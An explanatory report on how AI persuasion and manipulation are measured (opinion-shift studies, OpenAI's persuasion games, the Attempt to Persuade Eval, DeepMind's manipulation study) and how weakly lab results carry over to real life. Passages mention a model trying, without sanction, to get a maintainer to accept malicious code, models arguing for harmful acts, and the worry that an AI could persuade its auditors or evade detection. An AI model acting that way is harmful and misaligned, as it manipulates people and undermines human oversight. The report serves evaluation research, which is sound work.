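# Laboratory persuasion tests as evidence of AI's real-world influence

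## What do persuasion tests measure, and what are they meant to show?

Persuasion tests measure how well a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people think or do by communicating with them. University researchers, the companies that build the models, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute all run these tests. In a typical test, paid volunteers from an online panel talk to a chatbot about a political question for about ten minutes, and the researchers compare their opinions afterwards with those of people who talked about something else. In some tests, judges score the model's written arguments or a second model plays the person being persuaded, so the tests don't measure any change in people's opinions.

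People are interested in these results because of what a persuasive AI might do outside the test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes that prediction and describes two fears behind it. One is that AI could threaten elections and democratic institutions. The other is that an AI system unable to act in the world by itself could persuade people to act for it.

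### Persuasion, manipulation and behaviour

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion, because people can at least in theory resist persuasion but have no real chance to resist a serious threat.

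Manipulation and rational persuasion do harm in different ways, which is the reason for distinguishing them. The process of manipulation wrongs people whatever the outcome, because it bypasses their judgement. Rational persuasion doesn't wrong people in this way, but its outcome can still be harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone whom an AI persuades, with good arguments, to eat more healthily, and who then develops an eating disorder.

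In practice, manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart when the manipulation is harmful. A change of opinion looks the same on a rating scale whether a good argument or a manipulative tactic produced it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore calls its measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" and counts the model's manipulative tactics separately. The frequency of those tactics did not reliably predict how many minds changed.

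Persuasion tests also need to measure attitudes and behaviour separately, because a person can come to agree that fuel taxes should rise and then do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research from other fields in which effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behaviour. Some experiments therefore end by asking participants to do something that takes effort or money, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. These requests come closer to testing real-world action, though the stakes are usually small.

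### The harms behind the tests

Most of the experiments resemble mass political persuasion, in which a campaign or lobby tries to move all or part of an electorate over the weeks or months before a decision. Success is measured by the change in the total, regardless of which voters account for it, and a fraction of a percentage point can settle a close election. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms are already experimenting with AI text conversations to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

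A covert influence operation also targets a public, but conceals who is speaking. It can run for months or years across many accounts. Its operators may want to change votes, or only to get people to share the material or believe that a fringe opinion is common. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of such operations using AI to produce content quickly and in many languages, and of extremist groups using it to scale up recruitment. There is less evidence that the content works. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the output widely.

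A fraudster needs only one person to do one thing, such as transfer money, reveal a password or hire an applicant who does not exist. This may take a single email or several weeks of messages. Fraud differs from an election in how many people must be persuaded. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 people and deceives ten of them may make a lot of money, even though the effect across all recipients is only a tenth of a percentage point. The AI Security Institute notes that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies.

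The last harm, sustained influence over a chosen person, is the least like a ten-minute chat. The target might be an official, an employee with access to something valuable, or an engineer who checks an AI system's work. The influence can build over weeks or months, and it may need to produce only a single act, such as an approval the person would otherwise have withheld. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. They mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him, though nobody had set out to influence him. In a cyber security test in the summer of 2026, a model tried to persuade the volunteer who maintained an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The AI Security Institute, which ran the test, says it had not sanctioned the model's actions.

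### How a study arrives at a number

The main method in this field is the opinion-shift study, which compares people's stated views after a persuasive message or conversation with those of a control group. In an invented example, eight people each rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Four of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The other four, the control group, chat with the same model about gardening. Then everyone rates the statement again.

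| Person | Topic of conversation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Driving charge | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | Driving charge | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| C | Driving charge | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| D | Driving charge | 55 | 76 | +21 |
| **Average** | **Driving charge** | **40** | **52** | **+12** |
| E | Gardening | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| F | Gardening | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| G | Gardening | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| H | Gardening | 55 | 59 | +4 |
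| **Average** | **Gardening** | **40** | **42** | **+2** |

The people who heard the argument moved by 12 points on average. Those who talked about gardening moved by 2, because people do not give exactly the same answer twice. The 10-point difference is the average effect of the persuasion. It does not show differences between people, such as A not moving at all and D moving by 21.

The same eight people yield a very different figure if the researchers count supporters. After the conversations, three of the four people who discussed the charge (75%) are above 50, compared with one of the four gardeners (25%), so the effect is 50 percentage points. Both figures are accurate, but counting supporters gives a large effect here because B and C started just below the middle and a modest shift took them over it. Published studies use "percentage points" both for movement along a 0–100 scale and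 for a difference in the share of people who hold a view or do something, so readers have to check which one a headline figure refers to.

A third way to express the result is in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. The eight opening ratings have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the 10-point effect is about 0.8 standard deviations. In a more divided city, with a standard deviation of 25, the same effect would be 0.4. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare questions with different scales. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports both units for two versions of an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 13.83 points (0.65 standard deviations) in one and by 9.10 points (0.46) in the other, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 20 points in both. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has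 little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead converts standard deviations to a share of people. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations after one openly persuasive conversation was equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-option policy question.

Akbulut and colleagues use odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. In the invented example, the odds of supporting the charge are 3 to 1 in one group and 1 to 3 in the other, so the odds ratio is 9, although support is only three times as common in the first group.

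How much a result means also depends on the control group and on chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares persuasive conversations with a chat on a neutral topic, much like the gardening chat above. Akbulut and colleagues compare them with a set of cards that already argue for one side, which measures what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. A model would normally score lower on the second comparison, so the two kinds of result should not be ranked together. Eight people are too few to rule out chance, so real studies recruit hundreds or thousands and give a range with each estimate. For the fall of 13.83 points in *Just the Facts*, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.57 to 18.09.

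Whether a 10-point shift is large depends on what it is compared with. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of the large experiments, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice below one percentage point. Ten points is enormous by comparison, but a rating given minutes after a conversation is a different outcome from a vote on election day. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a 10-point shift on a 0–100 scale as roughly that of a person who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer and still preferring white wine.

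### From a test to a claim about safety

No ethics board would let researchers defraud their participants or turn an official against her employer to see whether a model can do it. Researchers instead run proxy evaluations, which test something easier to measure that stands in for the dangerous ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe how to do this in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, using cyberattacks as their example. The developer first writes down a risk model that specifies who would do the harm, by what means, and to whom. It then chooses tasks that call on the same abilities and measures the AI system on those. How well the results support conclusions about the dangerous ability depends on how closely the tasks match the real activity, and Goemans and colleagues want developers to supply evidence for that match.

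Persuasion tests often only loosely match the risk they are meant to assess. Suppose the risk is that a foreign agency uses hundreds of false accounts to turn a border region against a treaty, and the test is a single conversation about tax policy with British volunteers. The test provides evidence about whether the AI model can argue well, but not about whether the accounts would find an audience or escape detection.

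A developer may use a low score to support an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe in this respect because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how someone could use the system to cause unacceptable harm, then designs tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans should manage. If the system fails even after extra training on those tasks, the developer can argue that it could not carry out the plans either. The extra training is a form of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and if that effort is half-hearted, a failed test is weak evidence of inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers' early safety arguments to rely on this kind of reasoning. A high score rules out the argument but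 does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

How well a test result carries over to the real world depends largely on ecological validity, or how closely the test conditions match those in which the real behaviour would occur. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks and unrepresentative volunteers among the threats to this. Persuasion studies also have captive attention, because researchers pay people to stay in the conversation. Outside the study, a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate steps, each of which can fail. Tests in which another model plays the target are even less realistic, since a simulated person may not respond as a real one would.

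*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a test score can understate real-world ability as easily as overstate it. In persuasion tests, the laboratory gives the persuader an attentive listener, which few campaigns can count on, but it also limits the persuader to minutes when a real manipulator might have months, and research ethics restrict lying. Records of how people use chatbots in daily life avoid some of these problems, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that they are poorly suited to showing cause and effect. The most informative studies would assign people at random and then leave them to their ordinary lives, but few such studies exist.

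### Large effects indoors, small ones outside

Laboratory and real-world evidence suggest different conclusions about AI's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in text conversations in the laboratory, frontier models, the most capable available, now persuade people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. But when a chatbot inserted its arguments into people's ordinary use over eight weeks, Kalla measured a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single open conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation in the real world is widespread, or more effective than human manipulation.

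Kalla thinks survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli goes further, saying without qualification that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, is less sure. Linch places current models between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness, and gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, but acknowledges that the experiments may not show everything the models can do.

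These arguments are strongest where attention is scarce, as in an election. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the worry that an AI system with its own aims might persuade the people whose job is to audit it. The arguments have less force there, because auditors have to read what the system writes. Developers have made different decisions about what to test. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it checks for before a release, while Google DeepMind included tests of harmful manipulation in its safety reporting on Gemini 3 Pro.

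## How is a model's persuasiveness tested?

Persuasion tests differ mainly in whether the argument goes to a person, a judge or a second model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) write in *It's the Thought that Counts* that conversations with real people are the most realistic but are expensive and, on dangerous subjects, often unethical. They add that tests between models are less realistic but cheap, and can cover any subject.

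### Opinions before and after

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early opinion-shift study in April 2024 that used single written messages. The company picked 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Three people per claim each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four different instructions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The score was the average rise in support. The study had 3,832 participants, but only three people rated each argument.

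The human-written arguments persuaded readers most. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, came close enough that the difference could have been due to chance, and each generation of Claude scored higher than the one before. The most effective of the four instructions allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. That makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation for the results, but the control was easy to pass because people who know that water freezes at 0°C have no reason to change their answer. A control group that read about something else would also have shown how much people's answers on a subject like space ethics drift on their own. Anthropic warned that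 readers may report a larger change than they feel in order to seem cooperative, or may stick close to their first answer. The human writers were not experts in persuasion.

A persuader who sends a single message cannot answer objections, so later studies mostly use live conversations. Linch describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. No human persuaders took part, so the result did not show whether a person could have done as well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders. Both had 8 to 15 minutes, in a single session, to change someone's mind on a topic chosen in advance. Linch calls such set-ups "quite contrived".

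### Scoring the argument instead of the reader

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the o1 model, describes an argument-rating task based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. Users post an opinion with their reasons, and others argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". One opinion in OpenAI's description is that guests should take off their shoes by default.

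OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies written by Reddit users, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. Its models, including o1 and GPT-4o, scored at about the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI counted only scores above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance".

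The percentile compares the AI with people who chose to argue on a debate forum, not with people in general. Those people are probably better at arguing than the average person and worse than a professional negotiator. The percentile also doesn't show how large the difference is. If every human reply got a 3 and every AI reply got a 4, the AI would win every comparison and reach the 100th percentile with a lead of one point.

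The evaluators also need not share the poster's opinion, so they can give a 5 to a reply that would not have changed the poster's mind. Deltas record changed minds, but the posters never saw the AI replies in this test. According to Linch, GPT-4o ranked higher when researchers covertly posted its replies on the forum itself.

In a second rating task, OpenAI showed people two short political messages and asked which was more persuasive, as if they had seen both on social media. A version of o1 without its safety measures won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The release version refused to write the messages, so OpenAI left it out. This kind of win rate ranks one model against another but doesn't measure whether either message changes anyone's mind.

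### Games between two models

OpenAI has also used simulated conversations. In the game MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a victim who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often the con artist received any payment and what share of the available $100,000 it collected. OpenAI's o1 received a payment in 27% of the conversations but collected only 4% of the money, or roughly $15 per payment.

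The two scores can rank models differently, as OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) shows. GPT-4.5 received payments in 57% of its conversations, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. It had developed a strategy of asking for only $2 or $3. Deep research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, received payments less often but took 21% of the money, the highest share.

In MakeMeSay, the model under test receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get GPT-4o to say it. The model loses if it says the word first, or if GPT-4o can guess the codeword when told about the game at the end. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. Deep research, which took the most money in the other game, won only 24%, less than GPT-4o did in the same role. This suggests that the two games do not measure one general talent for persuasion.

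Both games leave out the risks that make real people cautious. GPT-4o loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money, and its training to be helpful may make it easy to persuade. The scores also measure only how well a model does against GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world influence also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and how that content reaches its audience over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a short game does not involve.

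Other researchers have automated the whole procedure. In *Persuade Me If You Can*, Bozdag et al. (2025) had models try to persuade one another, and measured how persuasive each model was and how easily it was persuaded. They present the method as a cheaper alternative to paying human annotators.

### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Deltas on ChangeMyView record which arguments changed real people's minds, so models' judgments can be checked against them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models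 scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5).

The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed with the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had succeeded, so the same persuader would look strong when tested on Gemini and weak when tested on GLM. The models generally gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. Replies that brought in new material did better with people but worse with models. Part of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the task, since another person who read the same post and reply might also misjudge whether the reply would persuade the poster.

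For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 participants in the UK. The participants gave their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs, using a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. Six models simulated each participant from a profile of that person's demographics and personality.

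When the models also received the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction. They still missed the person's final answer by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 of a step. Without the real starting opinion, all six failed. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real people did, but by smaller amounts. Most of the models also placed too many people in the neutral middle. None of the models could predict which comments people found convincing.

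This last failure is the most damaging for persuasion testing, which aims to tell convincing arguments from weak ones. Anthropic had the same problem in 2024, when it tried using models to score persuasiveness and their scores did not correlate well with human judgements. It suspected that models favour their own arguments or agree too readily. Games between models can still reveal a new tactic, such as GPT-4.5's small requests, but their scores do not indicate how many people would give in.

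### Willingness to persuade

A model may be able to persuade people of something harmful but refuse to try. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure how often models try. The model under test is told to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, in six categories that range from harmless facts through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as torture. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disbelieving the statement, and the conversation usually runs for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. The score doesn't depend on the simulated user's opinion, so the user's limited resemblance to a real person matters less than in MakeMePay.

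Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless statements. On the plainly harmful ones, GPT-4o attempted it in the first round for 59 out of 100, even though it refused every time the researchers directly asked for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made attempts in around 30% of cases. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued to a user who opposed the terrorist group ISIS that peaceful methods might not be enough. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost everything in this category. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates don't show how current models behave.

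The labels are reasonably reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. When other models served as judge, GPT-4o's own rate of persuasion attempts on the harmful statements ranged from 56% to 65%. However, the judge's ratings of how intense the attempts were, on a 100-level scale, were hardly better than chance.

The score measures a model's willingness to persuade, not its ability, because an attempt may persuade nobody. It also covers only what a model does when openly instructed to persuade. One category consists of statements in favour of weakening human control over AI. Kowal and colleagues point out that a model with its own aims might instead build a user's trust slowly and avoid detection, and their test does not look for this behaviour.

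### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured both willingness and success in the same experiments. Their study, published in March 2026, had 10,101 human participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In the public policy experiments, participants rated a national policy from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, and in the health experiments, they stated a preference between two invented supplements.

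About a third of the participants then read the one-sided cards that served as the control. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. It had instructions to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the other half.

The researchers called success "efficacy" and measured it separately for two groups. People who started on the opposite side counted if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already on the model's side counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These are the shares of people on the opposite side who crossed over:

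| Subject | Read cards | Chatted with AI that had only a goal | Chatted with AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The corresponding odds ratios for the AI told to manipulate, compared with the cards, are 2.10 for policy, 3.44 for finance and 1.42 for health. Success in one subject was a poor predictor of success in another. The figure for health is low partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, moved people more than the policy and finance cards did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The AI given only a goal did worse than the health cards among people who were neutral or already agreed with its position.

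Participants then faced choices that appeared to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. About 15% of people in each AI group donated in line with the model's goal, compared with 12% of those who read cards, but this difference could be chance. The effect on petitions was clearer, with 39% signing after talking to the AI given only a goal and 34% after reading cards. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative AI and 60% of those who talked to the AI given only a goal put bonus money into their chosen investment, compared with 52% of the control group. In health, the AI made no clear difference to how many people gave up bonus money for a trial of a supplement.

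Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US results were often similar. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A result from British volunteers may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would affect people in India.

The researchers measured the model's willingness to manipulate, which they called "propensity", as the share of its responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and unfair blame of an outside group. A judge model found these tactics in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a persuasive goal.

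In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any measure of success. In finance and health, the instructions sometimes helped, most clearly in the share of people who changed sides on health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations because they had checked the judge model only on that subject. The evidence that how often a model uses these tactics does not reliably predict its success therefore comes mainly from one of the three subjects.

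People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The rates are approximate. The judge model was right on about 95% of clear examples, but on a harder set it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time. When simulated participants replaced real ones, Gemini's rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively because no real person was exposed to the output. Either way, a test with simulated people can give a wrong estimate of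 how often a model manipulates, as well as of how well it persuades.

The following table compares the tests.

| Test | Outcome measured | Who is persuaded | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Change in support on a 1–7 scale | Readers | One message of about 250 words |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Change in stated opinion | People in live conversation | 8–15 minutes |
| ChangeMyView (OpenAI) | Grade from 1 to 5, converted to a percentile | Nobody; evaluators grade replies | One reply |
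| Political messages (OpenAI) | Which of two messages seems more persuasive | Nobody; people compare messages | Two short messages |
| MakeMePay (OpenAI) | Frequency of payment and share of money taken | GPT-4o | One conversation |
| MakeMeSay (OpenAI) | Share of games won | GPT-4o | One conversation |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval (Kowal and colleagues) | Attempt, no attempt or refusal | GPT-4o, but its opinion is not scored | Usually three rounds |
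| Google DeepMind (Akbulut and colleagues) | Changes in belief, actions taken and frequency of manipulative tactics | People in the UK, the US and India | One chat of at least five exchanges |

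## Is AI more persuasive than people, and why?

Experiments available by May 2025 found, on average, almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for every direct comparison up to that date. Of 112 papers, seven met their criteria, and these contained 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's lead is half a point, and it could plausibly be from about one point behind to two points ahead.

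The results varied widely around the average, and sampling error explains only about a quarter of that variation. This is unsurprising given how much the studies differed. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. One study asked people how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed, while another counted how often quiz takers picked the answer a persuader wanted.

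Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences between studies with a statistical model that combined the AI used, the format and the subject. The model accounted for 82% of the variation, but it was fitted to only 12 results, and they warn that it may be overfitted. It also implied that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4 when the other factors are equal. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of the early research, but it provides little evidence of what the best models could do in a conversation.

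The 2025 framework study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no significant difference between a Claude model and human campaign material. Newer models did better in a similar experiment in August 2025, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8).

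On a second issue, the minimum wage, a fault left the human video blank. Chen and colleagues instead used the video's result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points to 5.9. But a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the video lasted a minute at most and could not reply. The comparison may help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it does not show whether the AI would beat a person who had the same conversation.

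### Human persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which other researchers often cite under Philipp Schoenegger's name, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI the same persuasion task. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, which was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

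Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time, a lead of 7.6 percentage points for Claude. That lead was 3.5 points when the persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 when they argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy, which affected people's earnings, was 62.4% on questions where a human argued for the wrong answer and 55.1% where Claude did.

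The human persuaders were not very strong, though. They came from an online panel, had no particular skill in persuasion, and wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall advantage over people. Quiz takers chose the answer DeepSeek argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for people, and the difference could have been due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so Liu and colleagues had to compare DeepSeek with those from the first experiment.

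Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mostly because quiz takers became less willing to accept its wrong answers. When someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they were less likely to follow Claude afterwards, but this did not happen with human persuaders.

This kind of learning depends on people finding out that the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI still persuaded them 48% of the time,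 and the reliable one did no better. In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers, who were also ordinary participants, 65% of the time.

### AI against champions and professionals

To test AI against stronger human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions between October 2025 and May 2026, using ten UK policy questions. Participants rated their agreement on three 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged. The software then matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

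The weakest human group was 132 unprepared people from an online panel. To find more talented amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth back to face the AI.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and everyone else argued the same ones. After coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for a second attempt. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

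The effects and leads in this table are in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
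| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £10 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | About 6 weeks' notice; 16 hours of paid research; 7 hours of practice; 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

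The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on its result in the same experiment, while its other leads are based on its average across all three experiments, about 13 points. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points, so the gap narrowed by about two points.

The professional canvassers, who earned more than ten times the hourly pay of the random laypeople, did only about as well as the amateurs from the tournament. However, their usual work differs from a typed debate about policy, and the experiment does not show how they would have done on a doorstep.

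A few exceptional people could still beat the AI even if people are less persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader and found nobody above the AI's average. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, about four below that average. Because each person held only a modest number of conversations, the researchers' method pulled these estimates towards the group average, which makes exceptional people harder to detect. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

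Among people who started out against the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

### Why the AI won

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and told them to write messages of about 50 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day to keep the average close to the target.

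When the length and speed of the AI's messages were restricted, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants exchanged as many messages with the restricted AI as with the unrestricted one, so its lead had not come from keeping people in the conversation for more turns. But because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

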